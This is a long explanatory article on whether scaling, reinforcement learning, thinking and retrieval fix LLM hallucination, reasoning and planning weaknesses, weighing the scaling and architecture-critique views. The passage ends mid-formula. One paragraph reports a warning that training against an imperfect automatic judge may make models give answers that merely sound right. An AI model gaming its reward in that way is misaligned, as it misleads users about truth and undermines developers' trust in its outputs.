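# Do Current AI Techniques Fix the Weaknesses of Large Language Models? The Evidence on Both Sides

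## The weaknesses, the techniques and what it means for them to match

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs, and people use them to answer questions, write software and help with research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, calls the abilities of these systems "jagged" because the same system can do well on difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks.

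Developers use a range of techniques to reduce such failures, and researchers disagree about how much these techniques can achieve. Some expect further work along the same lines to be enough, some blame the design of language models, and others think the techniques work mainly on tasks where answers can be checked. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how developers build a model, because they apply each technique at a different stage.

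### How developers build a model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called weights or parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Training adjusts the weights automatically.

Pretraining comes first. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it is often the stage that takes the most computing power and data. The model processes an enormous body of text and predicts each next token, and an algorithm then shifts the weights so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. In symbols, the model gives a passage of n tokens the probability

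P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ given w₁) × … × P(wₙ given everything before it),

and pretraining raises this number for the passages in the collection. The formula has no term for truth. A model picks up facts because they help with prediction, and it picks up style, grammar and common mistakes for the same reason. A run lasts weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For most of the past decade, progress came largely from scaling: more parameters, more data and more computing power.

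Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a narrower set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply chosen examples, such as a large set of radiological images for a model that will work in medicine. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs and training rewards the kind they prefer. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article in the AI news publication Transformer, describes human feedback as pushing the model to express knowledge it already has in an agreeable way, which suggests that this kind of fine-tuning does not fill gaps in the model's knowledge.

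Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a newer kind of training that needs no human judge for each answer. The model attempts tasks with clear correct answers, such as programming problems or mathematical proofs. An automatic check passes or fails each attempt, and training reinforces whatever led to a pass. The check is one kind of verifier, which is any program, proof checker, test suite or person that can tell whether an output is correct. Transformer credits RLVR with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but notes that most of what models know still comes from pretraining.

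### What developers add when the model is in use

Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed. The remaining techniques change what the model does, or what information it is given, while it answers.

Thinking is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, which lets it spend more computation on the question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until it drowns. Without thinking, a model answered "sugar cube" and then explained away the fact that sugar is white. A model with thinking tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line and settled on the coffee bean. Thinking can also go wrong by becoming irrelevant or repetitive. Even so, thinking and the newer forms of training account for a growing share of the gains since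 January 2025, whereas earlier gains came mostly from making models larger.

Retrieval means fetching documents, from the web or a company's files, and placing them in the model's input so it can use them to answer. Tools let the model run a program, operate a browser or store notes. An agent combines a model with such tools to pursue a goal over many steps. It plans, acts and reacts to the results with little human supervision. Scaffolding is the software that connects the parts of an agent.

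### Three weaknesses

In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. Plausible falsehoods stated with confidence are called hallucinations, and they are the best-known weakness of language models.

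None of the chatbots abstained by saying "I don't know" or otherwise declining to answer. Abstaining at the right times depends on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. If a model's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the model has no good basis for deciding when to abstain.

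Unreliable reasoning is a different weakness, because the model may have every fact it needs. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, give the example of someone who wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres from home and asks whether to walk or drive. Gemini and DeepSeek recommended walking because the distance is so short, but the car has to be at the car wash too. The researchers wrote 1,145 questions with a hidden obstacle of this kind and tested 12 models on them. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases, and eight models scored below 30%. These figures do not measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately kept questions that had already produced failures.

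Planning means breaking a goal into steps, ordering them and revising them when something goes wrong. Suppose a company asks an agent to prepare its launch in a new market. The agent misreads one import cost early on, which makes the prices, the budget and the sales targets wrong, even though each later step may be sensible in itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with evidence up to December 2025, lists the tendency of simple errors to derail multi-step projects among the main limits of AI systems. Agents have improved since, though Transformer still describes the leading models as often unreliable on long tasks.

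### When a technique matches a weakness

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a hallucinating model to a student who guesses in an exam. The comparison can also illustrate remedies. Suppose the student cannot give the date of a treaty and writes down a likely-looking year. More study would help if the student never learned the date, and an open book would help if it contains the date and the student finds the page. A penalty for wrong answers would give the student a reason to leave some answers blank, though it would not add to what the student knows. With one point for a right answer, none for a blank and minus one for a wrong answer, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average, so the student should guess only when the chance of being right is above one half. Without the penalty, a guess can never score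 worse than a blank, and OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* gives the same explanation for why models keep guessing.

For a language model, pretraining on more text corresponds roughly to more study, retrieval to the open book, and scoring that punishes errors to the penalty. All three can lower the number of false answers, and they do it by acting on different causes. A technique matches a weakness when it acts on the cause of the failure, so that the failure falls under new conditions too and does not reappear in another form. Three questions test for this:

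1. Does the technique act on the cause of the failure?
2. Does the failure fall when only the technique changes?
3. Does the improvement survive harder or altered conditions, without a new failure taking its place?

The car-wash problem shows why the cause of a weakness needs checking. The models seem to have the everyday knowledge they need but not apply it, so adding more knowledge, for example through more training text, is a poor remedy. When Wu and colleagues removed the misleading framing and asked the models that had failed about the relevant fact again, the models produced it in most cases. Even when GLM-5.1 mentioned the obstacle, it went along with the impossible request 86.2% of the time. Adding irrelevant numbers to a question also made failures more common.

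Other errors that look just as silly have quite different causes. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which has one. Kalai and colleagues attribute such mistakes to models processing tokens rather than letters, so a word's spelling is not directly available to them.

It is hard to isolate the effect of one technique because a new model usually arrives with more data, different fine-tuning and better tools all at once, and a higher score doesn't show which of them caused the improvement. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and one question, the car wash at 100 metres, and changed only the instructions around it. Each version ran 20 times. The bare question never produced the right answer. Adding details about the user's car, including where it was parked, raised the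 success rate to 30%. Instructions to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering raised it to 85%, and combining all the additions raised it to 100%. Supplying facts therefore helped less than making the model state the goal first, which fits the diagnosis of unapplied knowledge. However, this evidence comes from only one question, one model and a small number of runs.

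The same remedy then did badly inside longer prompts, although tests of it alone had suggested that the problem was solved. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, reports that the step-by-step instructions on their own gave the right answer in 20 trials out of 20, and then in 100 out of 100. When the same instructions were placed inside two longer prompts like those companies use in finished products, they succeeded in six trials out of 20 with one prompt and in none with the other.

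A remedy can also work but cause a new problem. Training on human feedback has made models more truthful on several tests. However, the automatic judge that replaces human raters during training doesn't measure truth perfectly, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate (2026)* warns that training against it may encourage answers that merely sound right. Similarly, a student who faces a heavy enough penalty for wrong answers on an exam may leave blank questions that he could have answered.

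A weakness can have several causes, so a single technique is unlikely to fix it. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) reviewed the remedies for hallucination, which they group into prompting, retrieval, reasoning methods and changes to the model or its training. They concluded that no single approach removes the problem completely and that combinations look most promising. The table lists the main suspected causes of each weakness and the techniques developers aim at them. A technique's inclusion does not mean that it works.

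| Weakness | Suspected cause | Techniques aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | The fact is rare in the training text or missing from it | Scaling, retrieval |
| False facts | The model has learned the fact but fails to recall it | Thinking |
| False facts | Scoring rewards a guess over an admission of ignorance | Penalties for errors, training to abstain |
| Unreliable reasoning | The model does not apply knowledge it has | Thinking, step-by-step prompts |
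| Unreliable reasoning | Tokens hide a detail that the task needs, such as spelling | Tools, such as a short program |
| Unreliable reasoning | Pretraining gives too little practice at working problems out | RLVR |
| Poor planning | Early errors carry over into later steps | Verifiers, agents that check their own work |
| Poor planning | The model has a weak grasp of cause and effect | RLVR on longer tasks, new model designs |

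### Why benchmark scores do not settle the question

Most evidence about language models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that produce a score. A higher score after applying a technique is not enough to show that the technique matches a weakness. One reason is contamination, which means that the test questions, or close copies of them, may have been in the training data. A high score can then reflect memorized answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names contamination as one reason why test results are a poor guide to how systems perform in real use.

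Old tests also become too easy. By late 2025 leading models scored above 90% on a widely used collection of undergraduate-level exams, which left little room for any technique to show an effect. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes this saturation: once models master the easy majority of questions, only a few very hard ones still separate them, and those are expensive to write. Texas A&M (2026) reports that nearly 1,000 researchers worked together on one replacement, the 2,500-question Humanity's Last Exam. Such exams make differences between models visible again, but they tend to test highly specialised knowledge and probably reveal little about mistakes like the car-wash one.

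Even a new test of suitable difficulty usually reports an average, which combines different kinds of results. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's older model o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini. Yet o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy counts a false answer and an honest "I don't know" as the same failure. A technique that replaced false answers with "I don't know" would therefore not raise accuracy.

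Averages also hide inconsistency. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that at least one model had failed. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the figure fell to 85.8%. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers across the test involved visual perception, where more thinking helped far less than it did on text. A developer who looked only at the overall score could see that thinking raised the score but miss how little it helped with the most common kind of error.

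## The view that more of the same techniques will fix the weaknesses

Several leaders of the large AI laboratories expect today's weaknesses to shrink as developers apply more computing power to existing methods. One of them, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still believes "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he wrote in 2017. According to this hypothesis, clever new methods matter little, and results depend on a few ingredients, chiefly raw computing power, plenty of varied data, long training and an objective that keeps working as training grows.

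Proponents of this view point out that a model's average prediction error falls predictably with more computing power. Weaknesses that critics called fundamental have shrunk as computing power has grown, and when the gains from pretraining slowed, reinforcement learning and letting models think before they answer kept the improvement going. Proponents therefore argue that anyone who expects the next weakness to persist has to explain why.

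### How a scaling law works

The prediction error is called the loss, and it measures how much the actual text surprises the model. If a model gives a passage of n tokens the probability P(w₁, …, wₙ), its loss on that passage is

L = −(1/n) × ln P(w₁, …, wₙ).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. No model can reach a loss of zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

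A scaling law is an equation that researchers fit to the results of real training runs in order to predict the loss of larger ones. A common form is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−b),

where C is the computing power used in training, E is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes, and A and b are constants. Suppose that E is 1.7, A is 1 and b is 0.15, and count C in multiples of a first training run. These values are only illustrative.

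| Computing power | Loss | Fall from the row above | Fall per added unit of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | – | – |
| 10 | 2.41 | 0.29 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 2.20 | 0.21 | 0.0023 |
| 1,000 | 2.05 | 0.15 | 0.00016 |

Each tenfold increase in computing power removes about 29% of the loss remaining above the floor of 1.7. This regularity lets a laboratory plan an expensive training run with some confidence. But after each tenfold increase, an added unit of computing power reduces the loss by about one-fourteenth as much as before, and halving the removable loss takes roughly a hundred times the computing power.

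Steady progress therefore requires exponential growth in computing, which developers have so far supplied. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours (updated October 2026), puts the growth in training computation at more than fourfold a year. Better algorithms make each unit of computation about three times as effective each year, so effective computation grows about twelvefold. In the example above, that would remove about 31% of the removable loss every year. 80,000 Hours expects progress to slow around 2030 unless AI can sustain it by then, because investment and the research workforce cannot keep growing at current rates for much longer.

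The early evidence covered a limited range of model sizes. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a late 2024 article, reports that a 2020 study found the pattern in models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. A 2022 study, known as Chinchilla, found that developers with four times as much computing power should double both the size of the model and the amount of data. Neither study had a theory that guaranteed the same results at larger scales. Confidence in the laws rests on results from the years since, and in June 2026 Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* cited more than a decade of evidence.

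### The Bitter Lesson

Supporters of scaling also cite the history of AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract.

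Sutton argues that the pattern occurs because building in human knowledge helps at first, which rewards the researcher, but later plateaus. Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper, and search and learning can use as much of it as researchers can supply. The step-by-step instructions that solved the car-wash problem look like a small example of this pattern. They encode a person's idea of how to think, and they worked on their own but mostly failed inside longer prompts.

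"The Bitter Lesson" gives less support to language models in particular. Sutton wanted systems that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and pretraining on human text arguably produces the second kind. Patel, who has interviewed Sutton, describes him as sceptical of language models. Patel's tentative paraphrase of the objection is that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet. The essay is a good argument against hand-made fixes, but it leaves open which general method will work best.

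### What happened when pretraining slowed

In late 2024 the trend seemed to falter. Staff quoted anonymously in the press said that OpenAI's next model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reports that Google and Anthropic had similar disappointments. Good new training text was also becoming hard to find. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that "there is no wall."

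OpenAI had by then found another way to use computing power. It trained GPT-4o with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which produced o1. In 2023, GPT-4 had done little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that non-experts can't answer even with half an hour of web searching. o1 scored 70%, about as well as people with doctorates in the relevant field. 80,000 Hours adds that o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as OpenAI let it think for up to 100 times longer than normal.

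Amodei thinks reinforcement learning follows the same law. He told Patel that performance on a wide variety of tasks rises in proportion to the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase in training time brings a similar gain. He also expects the skills to carry over to tasks the models were not trained on, as happened with earlier models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of fiction and did poorly on other text. Training on a broad sample of the web then allowed GPT-2 to begin handling tasks that nobody had trained it for. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change now that developers are extending it from mathematics contests to many kinds of work.

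Pretraining also kept helping. Anthropic's Mythos model scored well above the trend on a combination of benchmarks, and 80,000 Hours says the leading explanation is a much larger pretraining run. But reinforcement learning has gone from a tiny share of training computation in 2024 to more than half now, so it can no longer grow much faster than the total.

### Predictions that models overtook

Part of the case rests on a list of things that people expected language models not to do, or not to do soon.

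In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it, because he believed no text explains this. Within months GPT-3.5 could answer a question about this with some consistency, and GPT-4 then answered it easily.

Doubts about AI's mathematical ability lasted longer. In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) recalls that few mathematicians had expected this so soon. Olympiad problems have known answers, so there was still good reason for caution about whether AI could do research. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart.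 Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* contrasts this with three years earlier, when leading models struggled with arithmetic.

Optimists underestimated the pace of progress too. In August 2025, the 80,000 Hours article's author predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models had saturated the benchmark by September 2026.

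The largest results came that autumn. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the problems and settled special cases of another 27%, and that 42% of the results came with complete machine-checked proofs. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. One paper, produced by a different procedure, proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about a function that governs how prime numbers are spaced. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought such a result "complete science fiction". On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the full hypothesis.

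A count over a list of problems is better evidence than famous cases, which can mislead. OpenAI's release included proofs for 90 problems on a "top 500" list of open problems ranked by AI systems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and finds no precedent for this in the history of science.

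Most of the 372 results in OpenAI's release are general proofs. Leech and colleagues found that only 78 of the results, or 21%, were counterexamples. A single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and a fast machine can look for one by trying many cases. The low share of counterexamples suggests that AI does not succeed mainly in this way.

### Whether the trend covers every weakness

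The record makes it risky to call any weakness permanent. It is weaker evidence that a particular weakness will go away, partly because the loss is an average over all tokens, so it can fall a lot while a model still gets a particular fact wrong. For example, a 500-token passage might give the year of a treaty as one token. Giving the correct year a probability of 90% adds about 0.1 to the passage's total loss, and giving it 1% adds about 4.6. Averaged over the passage, the difference is 0.009 per token. The first tenfold increase in the table lowered the loss by 0.29, more than thirty times as much.

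Scaling laws predict what a passage quoted by Simon Willison (2023) fairly calls "coarse-but-useful measures" of ability. A model can have a low average error and still have a serious fault. Transformer describes a study in which models were trained to give almost flawless driving directions for New York City, but their internal map of the city contained nonsensical routes. Similarly, the best model in the car-wash study avoided the trap only a little more than half the time, in the same year that AI systems proved theorems that experts had failed to prove for decades.

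The term "scaling law" has also changed its meaning. In the original studies, it meant an equation relating loss to computing power, data and model size. Amodei now uses it for growth in "general cognitive capabilities", whichever technique produces the growth. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, compares this to how people reinterpreted Moore's Law, originally an observation about the number of components on a chip, so that it would still hold. The objection has some force, because a law that counts any improvement from any source is much harder to refute than the original equation, which could fail a clear test. The improvement is real, but the equation did not predict that it would come from reinforcement learning.

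A list of overtaken predictions also leaves out the doubts that proved correct and the hopes that failed. Orion disappointed the people who built it. Critics have complained about hallucination for years, and popular chatbots were still inventing meanings for four-letter abbreviations in November 2025. The mathematical record likewise counts successes. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and the 372 with results are roughly 9% of them. That is a very high rate for problems this difficult, but it measures what the model can do at its best, and someone who relies on a model for everyday work also needs to know how often it makes mistakes.

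Supporters of scaling disagree about how much "more of the same" has to include. Reinforcement learning on reasoning did not seem to work before 2023, because models produced too few correct answers to reward. Larger pretrained models produced enough for the technique to work. One can read this as a success for scaling or as evidence that scaling also required a new idea. Transformer quotes Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, as saying that existing techniques might be enough "with some innovation", and that there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

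Amodei is more confident. He told Patel that he sees a 90% chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. About half of his remaining doubt concerns events such as a war that destroys chip factories. The rest concerns tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. But he says that skills models learn on verifiable tasks already carry over substantially to these.

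## The view that the weaknesses lie in the design of language models

Some researchers accept that scaling has worked so far but don't expect it to fix the main weaknesses. They attribute these weaknesses to the design of language models: the task the models train on, the weights that stay fixed after training, and the resulting unreliable picture of the world. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the dispute over whether scaling is enough "arguably the central disagreement" in forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

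### What the critics object to

Yann LeCun's prediction about objects on tables failed, but he has kept his larger view. In early 2025 he told the news agency AFP that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", as Fortune (2025) reported. He objects to training models to predict raw data, whether words or pixels, because they then have to account for a lot of detail that doesn't matter. Film of a glass sliding off a table, for example, contains thousands of glints and shadows that nobody could predict or would need to. LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses the data into an abstract description and predicts the next description, which might be little more than "the glass hits the floor". A second system would act, observe the consequences and learn from them. According to Transformer, a robot running one version of JEPA followed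 commands to move objects it had never seen before.

In its report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society, explains that systems which only read or watch typically learn correlations, while a system that acts can test what causes what. For example, someone who has only read about umbrellas knows that they appear when it rains, but opening one on a dry day shows that umbrellas do not cause rain. This objection applies more to pretraining than to reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and receives a result. AAAI also says that a physical body is not strictly necessary for learning about causes.

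Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a milder claim. He calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says that, now that scale is so large, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind until this year, wants AI to learn without any human examples. His AlphaZero program became better at chess than Stockfish, the program that grandmasters train against, without studying any human games. His new company aims to extend such learning far beyond games, but it has no product yet.

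Critics also point out how little experience people need to learn a skill. The Transformer article's author qualified for a driving licence in Florida after 50 hours of supervised driving, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles and still makes odd mistakes. The comparison is a little unfair, because a teenager has had years of practice at seeing and moving before the first lesson. It is also evidence against neural networks in general, since Waymo's system is not a language model.

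Another group wants to combine neural networks with symbols, the explicit rules and concepts that AI relied on before neural networks became dominant. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for such hybrids for decades. A rule such as "x plus zero equals x" holds for every number, whereas a network that learns from examples may fail on numbers unlike those in its training data. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, compares a language model to a net whose mesh gets finer with more data and parameters but still has holes. He wants to connect the model to a symbolic system whose concepts can change during use.

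### How many researchers agree

AAAI also surveyed its community, and 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Of the 475 participants, 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students.

The result shows wide doubt about scaling, but it is weaker evidence about particular weaknesses. The question covered all current AI approaches, not just language models, and someone who thought developers would soon fix hallucination but AGI was far away could have given the same answer. Participants also chose which topics to answer questions on. Only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots, so the 76% may reflect the views of a smaller group with a special interest in AGI. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques would have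 to provide at least half of what human-level reasoning requires.

The study ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, before AI systems solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad and went on to famous open problems. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, describes the more recent findings, from November, of a 12-member expert panel that Stanford University convenes every five years. The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but says that new, high-quality data is running short and that computing for the leading models costs too much. These problems of supply and cost would arise even if the design were sound. For further progress, the panel looks to better algorithms, smaller models and longer thinking, which developers already use.

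### Proofs that every model must fail

In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) make the much stronger claim that hallucination is mathematically inevitable for every language model, whatever its size or training. Their argument has three parts.

**Diagonalization.** Write all the models in a list and all the possible questions in another. Then define the true answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the true answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, and so on. With three models and yes-or-no questions, the result might look like this:

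| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Defined truth | no | yes | no |

Every model is wrong at least once, on the diagonal in bold. The method also works for an infinite list of models, as long as a program can generate the list. Mohsin and colleagues infer that no model can be free of hallucination.

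That inference goes too far. The construction defines the truth to contradict the models, whereas real facts do not depend on what models answer. A program outside the list that printed "no, yes, no" would get every question in the table right. More generally, the defined truth is itself computable, so some program outside the list answers every question correctly. The theorem therefore shows that no such list contains a perfect model for every possible truth, not that every model must be wrong about the actual world.

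A second theorem states that each model fails on infinitely many questions, but the published proof contains a slip. It assigns question k to the model numbered k mod (k+1), which means the remainder after dividing k by k+1. Because k is smaller than k+1, the remainder is always k. Question 5 goes to model 5, question 6 goes to model 6, and each model again has only one guaranteed failure. A different sequence repairs the proof:

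0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3, …

Every model appears infinitely often in this sequence, so each one fails infinitely often. These failures can still be rare. Model 0 appears about 1,414 times in the first million entries, or 0.14%, and its share keeps shrinking as the sequence continues. Other sequences would give other rates, because the theorem does not set a failure rate.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If a language model answered this question wrongly in only finitely many cases, say 5,000, a program could look up the right answers to those cases in a table and use the model for the rest. That program would solve the halting problem, so the model must be wrong in infinitely many cases.

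This proof is sound, but it only allows the model to answer yes or no. A more careful system could run the program for an hour and answer "yes" if it stops, "no" if the system can prove that it never will, and "I don't know" otherwise. It would abstain on infinitely many programs but never state a falsehood. The proof therefore rules out a system that answers every question and is always right, which is a much weaker conclusion than that hallucination is inevitable.

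**Limited capacity.** A model of finite size can store only a finite amount of information. N yes-or-no questions have 2^N possible sets of answers, while fewer than 2^(c+1) different models fit into c bits. Once N is larger than c, there are more sets of answers than models, so some sets have no model that reproduces them. A model with 500 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 8 trillion bits, so it cannot store the answers to much more than 8 trillion unrelated yes-or-no questions. This limit applies to what the weights hold, and retrieval gets around it by keeping facts in documents outside the model.

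Mohsin and colleagues add that learning m unrelated facts takes a number of examples proportional to (m/ε²) × log(m/δ), where ε is the tolerated error rate and δ is the chance of exceeding it. For a million facts, a 1% error rate and a 5% chance of exceeding it, that is about 168 billion examples if the constant of proportionality is one. This number is sufficient, but they treat it as necessary. If the examples are correct and each fact is equally likely to come up, about 17 million random examples give a 95% chance of seeing every fact at least once, and a learner that remembers them needs no more. Learning from real text is harder because some facts appear thousands of times and others once or never.

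All three arguments apply to any computable system with finite memory, so they would also hold for LeCun's architecture and for a hybrid that uses symbols. Mohsin and colleagues note that their first results do not depend on the architecture or the training method. The proofs therefore give no reason to prefer another design. They also do not show how often models get ordinary questions wrong, since the theorems are compatible with an error rate of one in three or one in a billion. The statistical theory of hallucination by Kalai and colleagues is more relevant to everyday use because it concerns error rates.

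### Whether scaling can make models reliable

Coveney and Succi (2025) argue in *The wall confronting large language models* that the scaling laws make it intractable to raise language models to the reliability that science requires. Because the exponents in these laws are small, further reductions in error require very large increases in computing power. In the earlier example, where the exponent was 0.15, cutting the removable loss to a tenth would take about 4.6 million times as much computing power. With an exponent of 0.05, it would take 10^20 times as much.

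Whether this is a wall depends on the exponent and on how long growth continues. If effective computing power kept growing twelvefold a year, the first reduction would take about six years and the second about 19, but growth at that rate may end around 2030. Coveney and Succi's argument is also about prediction error, and developers can make results reliable in other ways. Many of the mathematical proofs OpenAI released in October came with a complete machine check. An unreliable model can produce a reliable proof if a checker rejects its bad attempts, so the argument is strongest for unchecked answers.

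Coveney and Succi also suggest a cause for the small exponents. Language models learn well partly because they can turn inputs that follow a bell curve into outputs that do not, but the same ability may make errors accumulate. Coveney and Succi add that accidental correlations multiply as a data set grows, whatever the data is about. They recommend putting much more weight on understanding the structure of each problem, which is nearly the opposite of Sutton's advice in "The Bitter Lesson".

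Majumdar (2026) argues in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that each task has a ceiling on reliability that no model can exceed. This newer theory is more useful for choosing a technique because it divides the shortfall into a part that more context can remove and a part that comes from ambiguity in the task itself. For example, a model without the calendar can only guess when tomorrow's meeting starts, however large it is, but retrieval could solve the problem. No document will settle which of two poems is better, because the question itself is ambiguous. On this account, some apparent failures of the model occur because it wasn't given the information it needed.

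### Whether models form a picture of the world

A world model is an internal representation of how things are arranged and how they change, which a system can use to predict the results of an action. LeCun and others think that text prediction does not produce a dependable one. Older experiments provide evidence for and against this view.

In 2022 researchers trained a small GPT model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The model's internal activity still came to represent the board, and the model used this representation to play. Next-token prediction can therefore produce a world model, at least for a game with 64 squares and fixed rules.

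The later experiment with New York driving directions shows that a model can predict well with a nonsensical internal map. A map like that may be good enough for familiar journeys, but a driver who relied on it could get lost if a road closed. Each experiment used models trained on one narrow task, so neither settles what today's much larger models have learned.

Systems built as world models have not overcome this difficulty either. Google's Genie 3 turns a written description into a scene that an AI agent can move around in, but only for a few minutes and with few possible actions. The startup World Labs wrote that cities generated by Genie 3 and by its own comparable system can look perfect from above but lose coherence when someone drives through them. Oliver Cameron, who runs another world-model company, compares current world models to GPT-2, the language model from 2019. These products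 could improve quickly, as language models did, but they do not yet show that changing the design fixes the weakness.

Forecasting is a broader test because it requires some grasp of how events unfold, and models cannot memorize future events. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 330 questions about events from January to March 2026, all after the models' training data ended. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, gave the highest probability to the correct answer about 25% of the time. That is better than it sounds, because the agents had to come up with the possible answers themselves. GPT-5.5 moved towards the right answer before betting markets did on some questions, including the Super Bowl, but did significantly worse on others, such as the Grammy awards.

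### Whether models can learn after training

A language model with fixed weights has no way to build up experience as people do when they remember what they learned the day before. According to The Decoder, the basic shortcomings that the AAAI researchers identified include the inability to learn continuously and the lack of a structured memory for past events.

Knowledge in fixed weights also goes out of date. Mohsin and colleagues report that more than half of the facts in fast-changing fields can become outdated within six months. Updating the weights with new material can overwrite what the model learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Developers therefore mostly leave the weights unchanged and supply new information through retrieval or through notes that an agent writes for itself.

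FutureSim tests how well this substitute works. The agents went through the three months one day at a time. Each day they could search newly released news articles, see the answers to questions that had been settled and revise their forecasts. Goel and colleagues scored each forecast with a version of the Brier score:

score = 1 − Σ (p(o) − r(o))²

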